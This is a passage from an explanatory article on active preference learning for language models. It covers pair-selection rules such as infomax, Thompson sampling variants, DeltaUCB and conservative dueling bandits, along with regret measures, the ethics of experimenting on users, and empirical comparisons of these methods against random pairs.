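*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a version based on ranges instead of variances. For each answer, it takes the heads' average score r and their standard deviation σ, and sets an upper bound U = r + wσ and a lower bound L = r − wσ, where w is a setting. The chance that a rater prefers answer i to answer j then lies between

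1 / [1 + exp(−(L(i) − U(j)))] and 1 / [1 + exp(−(U(i) − L(j)))],

and infomax picks the pair with the widest range. This can exaggerate the uncertainty. If one head scores two answers 0 and 0 and another scores them 2 and 2, both heads consider the contest even, but the range is wide. The pipeline limits the problem by training every head to keep its scores centred near zero.

### Optimal experimental design

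Infomax evaluates each pair separately. If the reward model's estimate of how much raters care about length is uncertain, infomax could fill a whole batch with pairs that differ in length. Optimal experimental design, a long-established branch of statistics, chooses the comparisons in a batch together to reduce uncertainty in the whole preference estimate.

The usual starting point is a score that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with unknown weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this to the last layer of a reward model. They measure what a comparison contributes by its Fisher information, which for a single feature is

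p × (1 − p) × x².

Here x is the difference between the two answers in that feature, and p is the chance that the rater prefers the first. If the true weight is 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025 and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. The maximum is 0.44, at a difference of about 2.4, where raters choose the better answer 92% of the time. Nearly identical answers teach little because x is small. The same is true of very unequal answers because the outcome is predictable, and Shen and colleagues compare this case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. With many features, the ideal pair is two very different answers of about the same quality.

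With several features, the information is a matrix, and the developer needs to reduce it to one number. D-design maximises its determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose the features are length and formality, and each comparison changes one of them by 1, with p at one half. Two comparisons that change length give a determinant of 0, because they provide no information about formality. One comparison for each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, so this pair is better under D-design. A-design minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and V-design minimises the error in a chosen set of predictions.

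### Designed questions about images

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) uses V-design to learn one person's taste in images from a few choices. The system builds the text prompt behind each image in six steps, starting with a subject and adding words for ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. After each step, the user sees four images and picks one, so each episode yields six choices. The features of an image are the 768 numbers that CLIP, a model that relates text to images, assigns to its prompt.

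Finding the best questions directly is infeasible. The information in a choice depends on the user's taste, which is unknown at the start, so Schacht and colleagues treat all four images as equally likely to be picked. There are also too many possible prompts to compare, so they instead optimise how often each of four prompt generators uses each word at each step. A standard method can solve this problem to the global optimum, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor with a vocabulary of about 5,000 entries.

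Under the equal-likelihood assumption, the information depends only on how far apart the four options' features are, so the basic method can set all its word frequencies before the user answers anything. Thompson sampling, by contrast, depends on feedback along the way. Schacht and colleagues also describe an adaptive variant that recalculates the frequencies after each batch of choices.

The first test of the basic method used simulated users whose choices followed the assumed model exactly. One user's taste was the CLIP representation of a sentence about warm colours and bright sunshine. On average over 25 runs, designed questions recovered the user's taste more accurately than random questions did in the same number of episodes.

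In a harder test, GPT-4.1-mini acted as the rater for ten styles. After 50 episodes, the model trained on designed questions correctly predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% for random questions and 25% for guessing. Designed questions did better on seven styles, by up to 28 percentage points (cyberpunk), but worse on forest, landscape and noir, by up to 23 points (forest). The comparison is imperfect because each method was tested on its own episodes, and choices among very different images may be easier to predict.

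The evidence from people is very thin. Schacht and colleagues show sample images from a preliminary study with a participant who liked green landscapes, but give no accuracy figures for it.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Another group of methods selects pairs of answers for contrast instead of uncertainty. It draws on Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what it can already write. They claim that there are natural pairs of this kind for which training the model to imitate the better answer doesn't help, but training it to prefer that answer to the worse one raises the model above the better answer's level.

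The simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. DPO training taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but not how many. After training to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings hardly changed it.

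Geng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on an established dataset, in which GPT-4o had rated answers from much larger models, gave 63.0. The new method needed no judge, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption 80.5% of the time.

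They also offer a proof for a simple classifier, in which a student and two teachers are each a list of weights. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.6 and the teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Either teacher alone would be a poor guide. But training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and the difference between their weights, scaled to equal length, has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the true direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. The condition for improvement is

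(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap,

where a₁, a₂ and a₀ are the cosines of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and the overlap measures how closely the teachers' errors line up with the student's own. Here the left side is 0.128, so the overlap must be below about 0.21. With a large number of weights, unrelated errors rarely line up, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

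A larger gap in quality between the two answers helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Even with a gap, pairing the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, training can make good behaviour less likely.

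### Double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB

*ActiveUltraFeedback* turns this idea into two selection rules, both of which use the bounds U and L from its version of infomax.

Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a random score for every answer, with all values between L and U equally likely, and picks the answer with the highest draw. It then makes a new set of draws and picks the answer with the lowest. If both are the same answer, the redraw rule from double Thompson sampling applies. In symbols, with u(k) and v(k) as the two independent draws for answer k, the pair is

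i = the k with the highest u(k), and j = the k with the lowest v(k).

DeltaUCB has no random element. It picks the pair with the greatest optimistic chance that i beats j,

1 / [1 + exp(−(U(i) − L(j)))].

This chance rises with U(i) − L(j), so the rule pairs the answer that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound, provided they are different answers.

In the example with three heads and w = 1, the ranges are 1.98 to 2.09 for P, 1.90 to 2.10 for Q, −0.50 to 1.50 for R and −0.43 to 1.10 for S. The rules would ask about these pairs:

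| Rule | Pair shown |
|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | P and Q |
| Infomax | R and S |
| DeltaUCB | Q and R |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | P or Q, with R or S |

### Close calls and clear gaps

A label is more reliable when there is a clear gap in quality between the two answers. With the average scores in the example, a rater would prefer Q to R about 82% of the time, but P to Q only 51% of the time. Nearly half the labels for P and Q would therefore push the model in the opposite direction from the rest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes the weak results of regret-minimising rules, including double Thompson sampling, to pairs like P and Q, where both answers are strong, and describes large gaps as a less noisy training signal.

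*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are worth asking about because they are the most ambiguous pairs. But raters may not resolve the ambiguity. A nearly even split can mean that people are indifferent or that they have missed an important difference, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

The two views conflict partly because the data can serve different purposes. A reward model learns little from a label it could already predict. DPO, however, trains the language model on the text of both answers, so a pair can be useful even when the better answer is obvious. The recipe with two small models relies on such pairs and needs no new judgments. But there is little reason to pay a person for a label the system can predict.

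Double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB are a compromise, because an uncertain answer has wide bounds and is more likely to be picked. As the bounds narrow, both rules end up pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, even though the result is already predictable. The Fisher information formula leads to a different compromise. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing answers with varied features and moderately different scores, which excludes both near-duplicates and pairs whose result is easy to predict.

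### Effort spent on poor answers

The main objection to infomax is that it can ask people to judge answers nobody would use. In the example, all three heads score both R and S below P and Q. Asking about R and S would reduce the model's uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't change which answer ranks highest. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this is why infomax did well early in their experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

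*ActiveUltraFeedback* found a similar tendency in a pool of answers from 30 language models. Infomax picked answers from small, older models disproportionately often, probably because the quality of their answers varied so much. Recent large models reliably scored near the top, which left little uncertainty about them.

One reply is that poor answers become rare if the language model improves during collection. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew all their candidates from a fixed model, so the same kinds of weak answer kept appearing. In the later experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the model improved as judgments came in. Even the weaker candidates were answers the current model might give a user, so learning to rank them was less likely to be wasted.

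Learning about weak answers also helps when the language model trains on the contrast between its highest-scored and lowest-scored candidates, as it did in that experiment. If the reward model gives a good answer the lowest score, this training can push the language model away from that answer.

Infomax was much more successful in this second experiment, but the improving model may not be the reason, because Asghari and colleagues also used a larger language model, ten times as many heads and fewer candidates. They also didn't include double Thompson sampling in the comparison.

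When the candidates are already good, there may also be less reason to select pairs at all. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little or no benefit over random pairs in online DPO, and attributed this partly to the rich variety of candidates the current model produces. It tested only one active method, which chose prompts by the model's uncertainty and then filtered pairs by the gap between their two scores.

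## Does it matter what people see while the system learns?

The case for infomax assumes that the rater is a paid annotator, who loses little by reading a poor answer. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback from ordinary users as a separate case. People use a chatbot to get help, so the quality of every answer they see matters. The paper's example is ChatGPT, a commercial system that asks users to compare two answers while keeping both good.

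When users judge the options, the relevant measure is therefore cumulative regret rather than simple regret. The distinction matters because no single selection rule is best at minimizing both.

### Why no rule is best at both

Low cumulative regret leads to fairly low simple regret. Suppose a system stops after n showings and picks its final option at random, in proportion to how often it showed each one. Bubeck and colleagues point out that its average simple regret then equals its average cumulative regret divided by n. If a rule lost 80 likes over a million showings, its final option would get, on average, 0.00008 fewer likes per showing than the best one.

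Other rules can do far better on simple regret, however. Uniform allocation shows every option equally often and finally picks the one with the highest share of likes. With K options, its average simple regret is at most the sum of

d × exp(−d² × n/K)

over the inferior options, where d is the gap between an option's like rate and the best one. In the writing assistant, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so this limit is 0.037 after 300 showings, 0.005 after 900 and 0.000005 after 3,000. But those 3,000 showings lose 400 likes.

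Bubeck and colleagues prove that a rule with very low cumulative regret can't match this exponential fall. Suppose a rule's cumulative regret grows no faster than some function g(n) on every problem with likes and dislikes. Take any three or more options with different like rates, all below 1. For at least one way of ordering them, the rule's average simple regret is at least

(d/2) × exp(−D × g(n)),

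where d is now the gap between the best two options and D is a constant. The ordering matters only because a rule that always picked the first option on the list would sometimes be right by luck. If cumulative regret grows as ln n, the best rate possible, the expression becomes (d/2) × n^(−D), which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose users happen to dislike the best option every time they see it. A rule with logarithmic regret will treat it as inferior and show it only about c × ln n times, for some constant c. If its true like rate is 0.7, the chance of that many dislikes in a row is 0.3^(c ln n), or about n^(−1.2c). Uniform allocation among three options would show it n/3 times, and the chance of nothing but dislikes would fall by 70% each time it was shown.

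Developers can balance the two aims. Bubeck and colleagues analysed an optimistic rule with an exploration setting α, which must be greater than 1. A higher α raises the upper limit on cumulative regret, but the upper limit on simple regret eventually falls faster, as n^(−2(α−1)), which is 1/n for α = 1.5 and 1/n² for α = 2.

This conflict may have little effect on runs of ordinary length. Bubeck and colleagues stress that their theorem describes very long runs. With a moderate number of showings, the optimistic rule can have lower simple regret than uniform allocation, especially when there are so many options that uniform allocation shows each one only a few times. In their two simulations, each with 20 options and averaged over 10,000 runs, neither rule was clearly better for small numbers of showings, but the optimistic rule did better after that. Uniform allocation didn't overtake it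 within the range they plotted, and by the time it would have, simple regret is usually too small to matter. A developer with a limited annotation budget can therefore do well with a rule designed for users.

Successive Rejects avoids much of the waste of uniform allocation. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases, shows the remaining options equally often in each phase, and then drops the one with the lowest share of likes. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the method's simple regret also falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to n / (H × ln K), where H is the sum of 1/d² over the inferior options. In the writing assistant, H is about 111, and style A accounts for 100 of it, so almost all the difficulty is in telling A from B.

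### Top-two Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has low cumulative regret, so it is slow to confirm which option is best once one is clearly ahead. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) gives the example of an option with a 95% posterior probability of being the best. The system shows a different option only about one time in 20, so it takes a long time to raise that probability to 99%.

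Russo's repair, top-two Thompson sampling, adds a step:

1. The system makes an ordinary Thompson draw, which picks a leader.
2. With probability β, usually one half, the rater sees the leader.
3. Otherwise, the system repeats the draw until a different option wins, and the rater sees that one.

If p(i) is the chance that ordinary Thompson sampling would show option i, top-two sampling shows it with probability

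p(i) × [β + (1 − β) × the sum of p(j) / (1 − p(j)) over the other options j].

With β at one half, top-two sampling on the writing assistant's current records would show A 48% of the time, B 37% and C 15%. Ordinary Thompson sampling would show them 70%, 22% and 9% of the time. On the records ten times as long, ordinary Thompson sampling shows B only 2% of the time. Top-two sampling would show A and B about equally and C almost never, because only B could still plausibly replace A.

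Russo proves that the posterior probability that some other option is best falls exponentially under this rule, but only polynomially under ordinary Thompson sampling. With the ideal β, the rate is the fastest any rule can achieve. With β at one half, the rate is at least half that on every problem, so reaching high confidence takes at most about twice as many judgments as with the ideal β. The proofs require strong conditions on the prior.

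In a simulation with five options and true like rates from 0.1 to 0.5, ordinary Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as quickly as the top-two rule. But it needed over 60% more judgments than the top-two rule to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%. Uniform allocation needed more than twice as many judgments as the top-two rule.

The top-two rule also showed raters better options on average than uniform allocation did. By the time it reached 99.9% confidence, it had used about half of its showings on the best option and most of the rest on the second best. Its average loss was therefore between about 0.05 and 0.13 likes per showing, compared with 0.2 for uniform allocation. Russo notes that in a clinical trial, rules of this kind would give fewer patients very poor treatments.

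Top-two sampling suits a test that ends with a decision, but it is a poor rule for a permanent service. Once it was clear that B was best, half of the writing assistant's users would still see another style. That would lose at least 50 likes per 1,000 showings, compared with 13 for epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1.

### What a comparison costs

The figures so far are for raters who each see one option. When a rater sees two, the system can show an experimental option alongside its current favourite instead of replacing it. The loss in quality then depends on which of the two options is counted.

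Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, define both measures in terms of each option's usefulness to the user. If u is the usefulness of the best option and the user sees options i and j, then

weak regret = u − max(u(i), u(j)), and

strong regret = u − [u(i) + u(j)] / 2.

This version of strong regret averages the two options, while the convention in the Stanford course counts only the worse one. Either measure is zero only when the best option fills both places on the screen.

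Suppose the writing assistant shows its best style, B, next to C, and usefulness equals the true like rate. Weak regret is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, because B is there for the user to take. Strong regret is 0.7 − (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.15. Over a thousand such comparisons, the experiment with C costs nothing on the weak measure and 150 likes on the strong one. Other pairs give these figures:

| Pair shown | Weak regret | Strong regret |
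|---|---|---|
| B and B | 0 | 0 |
| B and A | 0 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under the weak measure, adding an experiment can even help the user. While the system wrongly ranks A first, showing A alone gives a loss of 0.1. Showing A next to a random rival lowers the average loss to 0.05, because the rival is B half the time.

The right measure depends on the product. Chen and Frazier's examples for weak regret are a food delivery app and a site that lists live broadcasters, where users are satisfied as long as their favourite is on the list. Their example for strong regret is a test of two search engines that mixes both sets of results into one list, so that poor results from one engine take up space. A chatbot that shows two long answers falls in between, because the user can take the better answer but has to read both and recognise which is better.

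Under weak regret, the system can keep experimenting forever with limited total regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, tracks each option's lead, which is its wins minus its losses. In the first round, two random options meet, and the winner then faces each of the others in turn. Each contest continues until one of the two has a higher lead than any option had before. The winner of the round keeps its lead in the next one, so every challenger starts further behind than in the round before.

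With three options, if the best one wins at least 60% of its comparisons with each rival, a challenger has at most a 20% chance of displacing it at the start of the second round and 0.5% at the start of the fifth. These chances shrink so quickly that the expected number of comparisons without the best option stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Strong regret has no such limit, because every comparison between two different options includes at least one inferior option. In the worst case, it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

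The limit on comparisons that leave out the best option can be large when options are close. For three options, Chen and Frazier's formula gives a limit of about 150 if preferences in the closest pair split 80 to 20, but about 42,500 if they split 60 to 40. In their simulation with 50 options and 80-to-20 splits, the algorithm found the best option after about 500 comparisons, while an optimistic rule designed for strong regret was still adding regret at a nearly constant rate.

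### One rule for users, another for annotators

Liu and colleagues built the distinction between users and annotators into a system called SEA, which trains a language model while it collects judgments. Like the system that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, it uses an ensemble of reward-model heads. It picks the first answer in each pair as double Thompson sampling does. The second depends on who is judging:

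- For users, the system picks the second answer by double Thompson sampling too.
- For annotators, it picks the answer whose contest with the first is most uncertain, which is infomax with one of the two answers already fixed.

In the annotator's pair, one answer is probably good and the other is there to be informative.

The researchers compared both versions with a third rule that chose the whole pair for its uncertainty. The task was to summarise online posts, with a separate reward model as the rater. They separately measured the quality of the answers shown during learning and the quality of the trained model.

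The user rule, designed to show good answers during learning, showed the best ones, and the pure uncertainty rule showed the worst. The trained model improved fastest with the annotator rule, which was designed for that purpose, followed by the uncertainty rule and then the user rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned less under the user rule because that rule kept pairing answers of similarly high quality, which produce only small corrections in training.

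These results conflict with those of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found that double Thompson sampling beat infomax for the final system too. The difference may be because their language model never changed, whereas SEA trained its model on the pairs, which made the contrast between the two answers matter more.

SEA's main experiments used the annotator rule on Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many judgments as online training with passive exploration to reach the same quality. The simulated rater always chose the higher-scoring answer, so it never made the inconsistent choices that people make.

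### Learning a student's taste in 24 questions

SEA learns one standard of quality for everyone. If users have different tastes, the system has to learn about each person while that person is waiting for help, and a session may end before the person benefits from the learning.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark for this problem. Each student asks 24 questions and does not return. For each question, the system chooses two of six teaching styles, and the student picks the better answer. The styles are a rigorous prover, a tutor who works through examples, a Socratic guide, a tutor who uses intuition and analogies, a concise cheat sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. The same student may want a proof for one question and numbered steps for another.

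The benchmark uses strong regret and adds the two answers' gaps instead of averaging them, so its figures are twice as large. Because the two styles must differ, even a system that knew every student's taste would have regret equal to the gap between the best and second-best styles. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable regret and call the rest excess regret. Random pairs have an excess regret of about 0.28 per question, on a scale where each answer's usefulness is at most 1. A method's score is the percentage of the random pairs' excess regret that it removes.

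The paper's method, CODuel, learns how tastes vary among earlier students and uses this as the starting point for each new student. It then updates its estimate after every choice. It stops using its model of earlier students if that model doesn't predict choices better than learning each student's tastes from scratch.

Puech and colleagues tested the methods on three groups of 350 arriving students, with topics and students they hadn't used in development. The first group drew on eight written profiles. The second combined traits such as preferred length and tone, and the third added two personal quirks to each student.

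| Method | How it learns | Profiles | Traits | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Doesn't learn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed pair | Shows everyone the pair that did best in development | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| RUCB | Keeps one set of preferences for all students and questions | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| COLDB | Groups students with similar estimated tastes | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS | Uses Thompson sampling that starts from the average taste | 23 | 37 | 38 |
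| CODuel without transfer | Learns each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CoLSTIM | Learns each student from scratch, with extra exploration | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| CODuel | Starts from the range of earlier students' tastes | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Linear oracle | Knows each student's best settings in advance | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret, a little over half of what the oracle removed with the same information about styles and questions.

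Deliberate exploration contributed almost nothing to CODuel's performance. The method can show a worse pair of styles now if it predicts that the student's choice will improve later answers in the session. In development tests, this reduced excess regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing what the method had learned from earlier students raised excess regret by 29% to 31%. In a short session where both answers count, knowing the range of other people's tastes seems far more useful than experimenting on the person asking.

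A language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the students by reading each student's profile and choosing between the answers. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This supports using the model in place of a person guessing what a student would like, but it provides no evidence about learning. Puech and colleagues caution that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. A system with low regret on this benchmark could therefore still tutor poorly.

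### Keeping quality above a baseline

A new system often replaces one that already works acceptably. Its developers may be willing to experiment as long as users don't end up much worse off than before. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) turns this condition into a constraint on which pairs the system may show.

They give each option a score s, which is its chance of beating the best option available for that request. The best option has a score of 0.5, because it would tie with itself. The existing system supplies one option in each round, called the baseline. At every point in the run, the options shown so far must satisfy

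sum of the better score in each pair ≥ (1 − α) × sum of the baseline's scores,

where α is the loss that the developer will accept.

Suppose the baseline always scores 0.4 and α is 0.05, so the better option's score must average at least 0.38 across the pairs shown so far. The system can't begin with two options that both score 0.2. If it first shows two pairs that contain the best option, each exceeds the minimum by 0.12, and the combined surplus of 0.24 covers the weak pair's shortfall of 0.18. The constraint therefore delays risky experiments until the system has built up enough surplus.

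The system doesn't know the scores of new options, so it relies on cautious estimates and falls back on the baseline when an experiment might exceed the budget. When people give numerical ratings to single options, it can show the baseline and wait. The equivalent for pairs is to show the baseline next to itself, but a rater's choice between two identical answers is random and contains no information about any option. The system would therefore stop learning whenever it was too uncertain to experiment safely.

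Deb and colleagues solve this by pairing the baseline with an informative option. The constraint counts only the better option in a pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe, however bad the other option is. Among the options that might still be the best, they choose the one whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. They prove that such a pair keeps at least half of the uncertainty, by their measure, of the experiment it replaces, so learning continues. In the example, each fallback also adds at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget, and nine of them would add enough to allow the weak pair.

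The experiments tested two versions on artificial problems, each with 50 runs of 10,000 rounds. The safety ratio in the table is the total score of the better options shown, divided by the baseline's total. Regret here means strong regret.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio without the constraint | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the minimum | About 100 | About 190 |
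| Lowest ratio with the constraint | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret compared with no constraint | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

The unconstrained rules broke the limit only in the first 1% to 2% of the run. Keeping within the limit throughout raised total regret by 39% in one case and 169% in the other. Always showing the baseline would have produced 3.5 and 2.47 times the regret of the constrained rules. How much the constraint raises regret depends on how strict the limit is. On the second problem, the constrained rule did at least as well as the unconstrained one when α was 0.05 or higher, or when there were only ten options.

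In theory, the extra regret on the first type of problem stays below a fixed amount, so it matters less the longer the system runs. But the experiments used settings that the proofs don't cover, so their safety record is an empirical result. The basic method also assumes that the developer knows the baseline's scores, though an extension needs only upper and lower limits for them.

### Experimenting on people who asked for help

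Regret is a total across all users, so a like lost with one person can be made up with another. Whether a company may make that trade on its users' behalf is an ethical question.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (October 2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued that systems that experiment on their own raise questions that earlier large-scale experiments on users did not settle. They considered these questions urgent because such systems were reaching services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. The page for Microsoft's related research project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, adds that there had been very little debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments are designed and how they affect people.

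*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) equates the risk of exploration with the risk of releasing an untested system. Its examples come from self-driving cars, including the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. A writing assistant can do much less damage, but a chatbot also answers questions about medicines and debts. In a like rate, a dislike counts the same whether the answer was dangerous or dull.

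There is also an ethical case for exploring. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) describes large platforms as ideal laboratories and cites the view that experiments are everywhere and often benefit the individuals involved. Refusing to experiment also harms users, since a writing assistant locked in to A loses far more likes than it would by occasionally showing a random option.

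That argument is strongest when the possible harm is small and the people who take the risk also share the benefit. A regular user of the writing assistant who sees an odd style today will get better letters next month. But TutorDuel's students leave after one session, so what the system learns from their last few answers helps only later students. Critics of online experiments have proposed asking users for explicit consent, as websites do for cookies, and setting up an independent board to hear complaints.

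Developers can also remove unsafe or false answers from the pool before the selection rule runs, so that exploration affects only matters such as tone and length. Showing the exploratory answer next to the favourite also helps, provided the user can tell which is better. The baseline constraint applies to the running total, so after enough good pairs the system can show someone two poor answers and still satisfy it. Deb and colleagues list a stricter version, which every pair would have to meet, as an open problem.

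## Are uncertainty estimates worth their cost?

Thompson sampling and infomax need an estimate of how uncertain each score is. When every prompt gets new candidates, this requires training an ensemble and generating many answers to each prompt, of which the rater sees only two. Softmax and greedy selection need only the scores, and choosing pairs at random needs neither scores nor uncertainty estimates. The extra work is worthwhile if it saves enough judgments or produces a better model from the same number of judgments.

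Three large comparisons on language models had conflicting results. In two experiments at Google DeepMind, systems that used uncertainty reached a given quality with about a tenth of the judgments. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, from a group at ETH Zurich, found that the same selection rules mostly did worse than choosing pairs at random. All three comparisons used models in place of live human raters.

### Double Thompson sampling against passive exploration

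Dwaracherla and colleagues compared passive exploration, softmax, infomax and double Thompson sampling while keeping the language model fixed. They tested each trained reward model on 2,048 new prompts. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer this answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

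Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. With about 3,000 judgments, it matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind. Softmax did at least as well as any other rule that used only a score, but even at its best temperatures it ended well below double Thompson sampling.

The reduction in judgments grew with the amount of feedback, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of judgments. But the win rates of all four rules also appeared to level off. If passive exploration levels off at a lower win rate than double Thompson sampling, the ratio of judgments it needs to those double Thompson sampling needs grows without limit as the target win rate approaches passive exploration's maximum. This may explain part of the growing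 advantage, so the tenfold figure applies only to the win rate at which they measured it.

Two checks suggest that the uncertainty estimates themselves were useful. Making a single reward-model head up to sixteen times wider didn't improve it substantially, so the ensemble's advantage probably didn't come just from having more parameters. The ensemble was also much better than a single head at predicting several related choices together, though no better at predicting individual choices.

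An ensemble can allow for a strong rater preference it hasn't learned yet, even when its average prediction matches a single head's. Suppose half the ensemble's heads give a 0.9 chance that a rater will pick the shorter of two answers, and the other half give 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as a single head that predicts 0.5. The single head gives a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, that raters will pick the shorter answer ten times in a row. The ensemble gives the average of 0.9¹⁰ and 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.17.

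Double Thompson sampling also corrected the error that softmax never did, on the prompt where the simulated rater preferred one answer 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's prediction for that answer was below 50% at some points during training, but the upper end of its uncertainty range (two standard deviations) stayed above 50%, and the prediction itself eventually rose above 50%.

Dwaracherla and colleagues credit the recovery to the system resolving its uncertainty. Because the prompt came from the evaluation set, the prediction must have improved through judgments on other prompts, not on these two answers. Even with direct comparisons, it would take about 170 to distinguish a 57.5% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence.

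### Infomax with a model that keeps learning

Asghari and colleagues reported a similar saving in March 2026 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their system chose pairs by infomax and updated the language model after every batch. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the offline version neither updated the model during collection nor selected pairs. Two intermediate versions, periodic and online RLHF, help separate these effects because they updated the model but showed the rater random pairs. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, both helped but still performed worse than the infomax version.

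Comparing online RLHF with infomax is the fairest way to measure the effect of exploration, because the two versions train the language model in much the same way and differ mainly in which pairs the rater sees. Infomax also uses a more complex network to compute scores, but that network did not improve the other versions. Asghari and colleagues plot the contribution of each step but give a number only for the total saving, which is tenfold and comes from both exploration and frequent updates.

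The online version also needed a fix unrelated to uncertainty. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In this system, an answer's training signal is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimated probability that the answer beats its rival. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, which they call an affirmative nudge, so that training encourages winners slightly more and discourages losers slightly less. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate. They also tried updating the language model without a reward model, as DPO does, but the results were not competitive.

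The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. It predicts that a million choices with infomax would match a billion with offline RLHF, although the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n choices,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between the methods. A larger b means faster improvement. With these curves, the saving grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. A saving of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.7, the saving at a million choices would be about 150.

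The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100%, but all the curves in the 2024 experiment seemed to level off below that. According to The Weekly Salt, the saving is solid inside the simulator, but there is weaker evidence that the trend would hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger models.

### When random pairs did better

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the finished datasets instead of a system that learns as it collects data. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each wrote one answer to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two answers, and a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, judged them by rating each for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the higher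 average rating won.

The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with DPO to produce a chatbot and once, separately, as a reward model. They tested the chatbots on four benchmarks and the reward models on RewardBench 2. Before this training, the average scores were 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the improvements, along with the judge's average ratings of the winning and losing answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

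| How the pairs were chosen | DPO gain | Reward-model gain | Winner's rating | Loser's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
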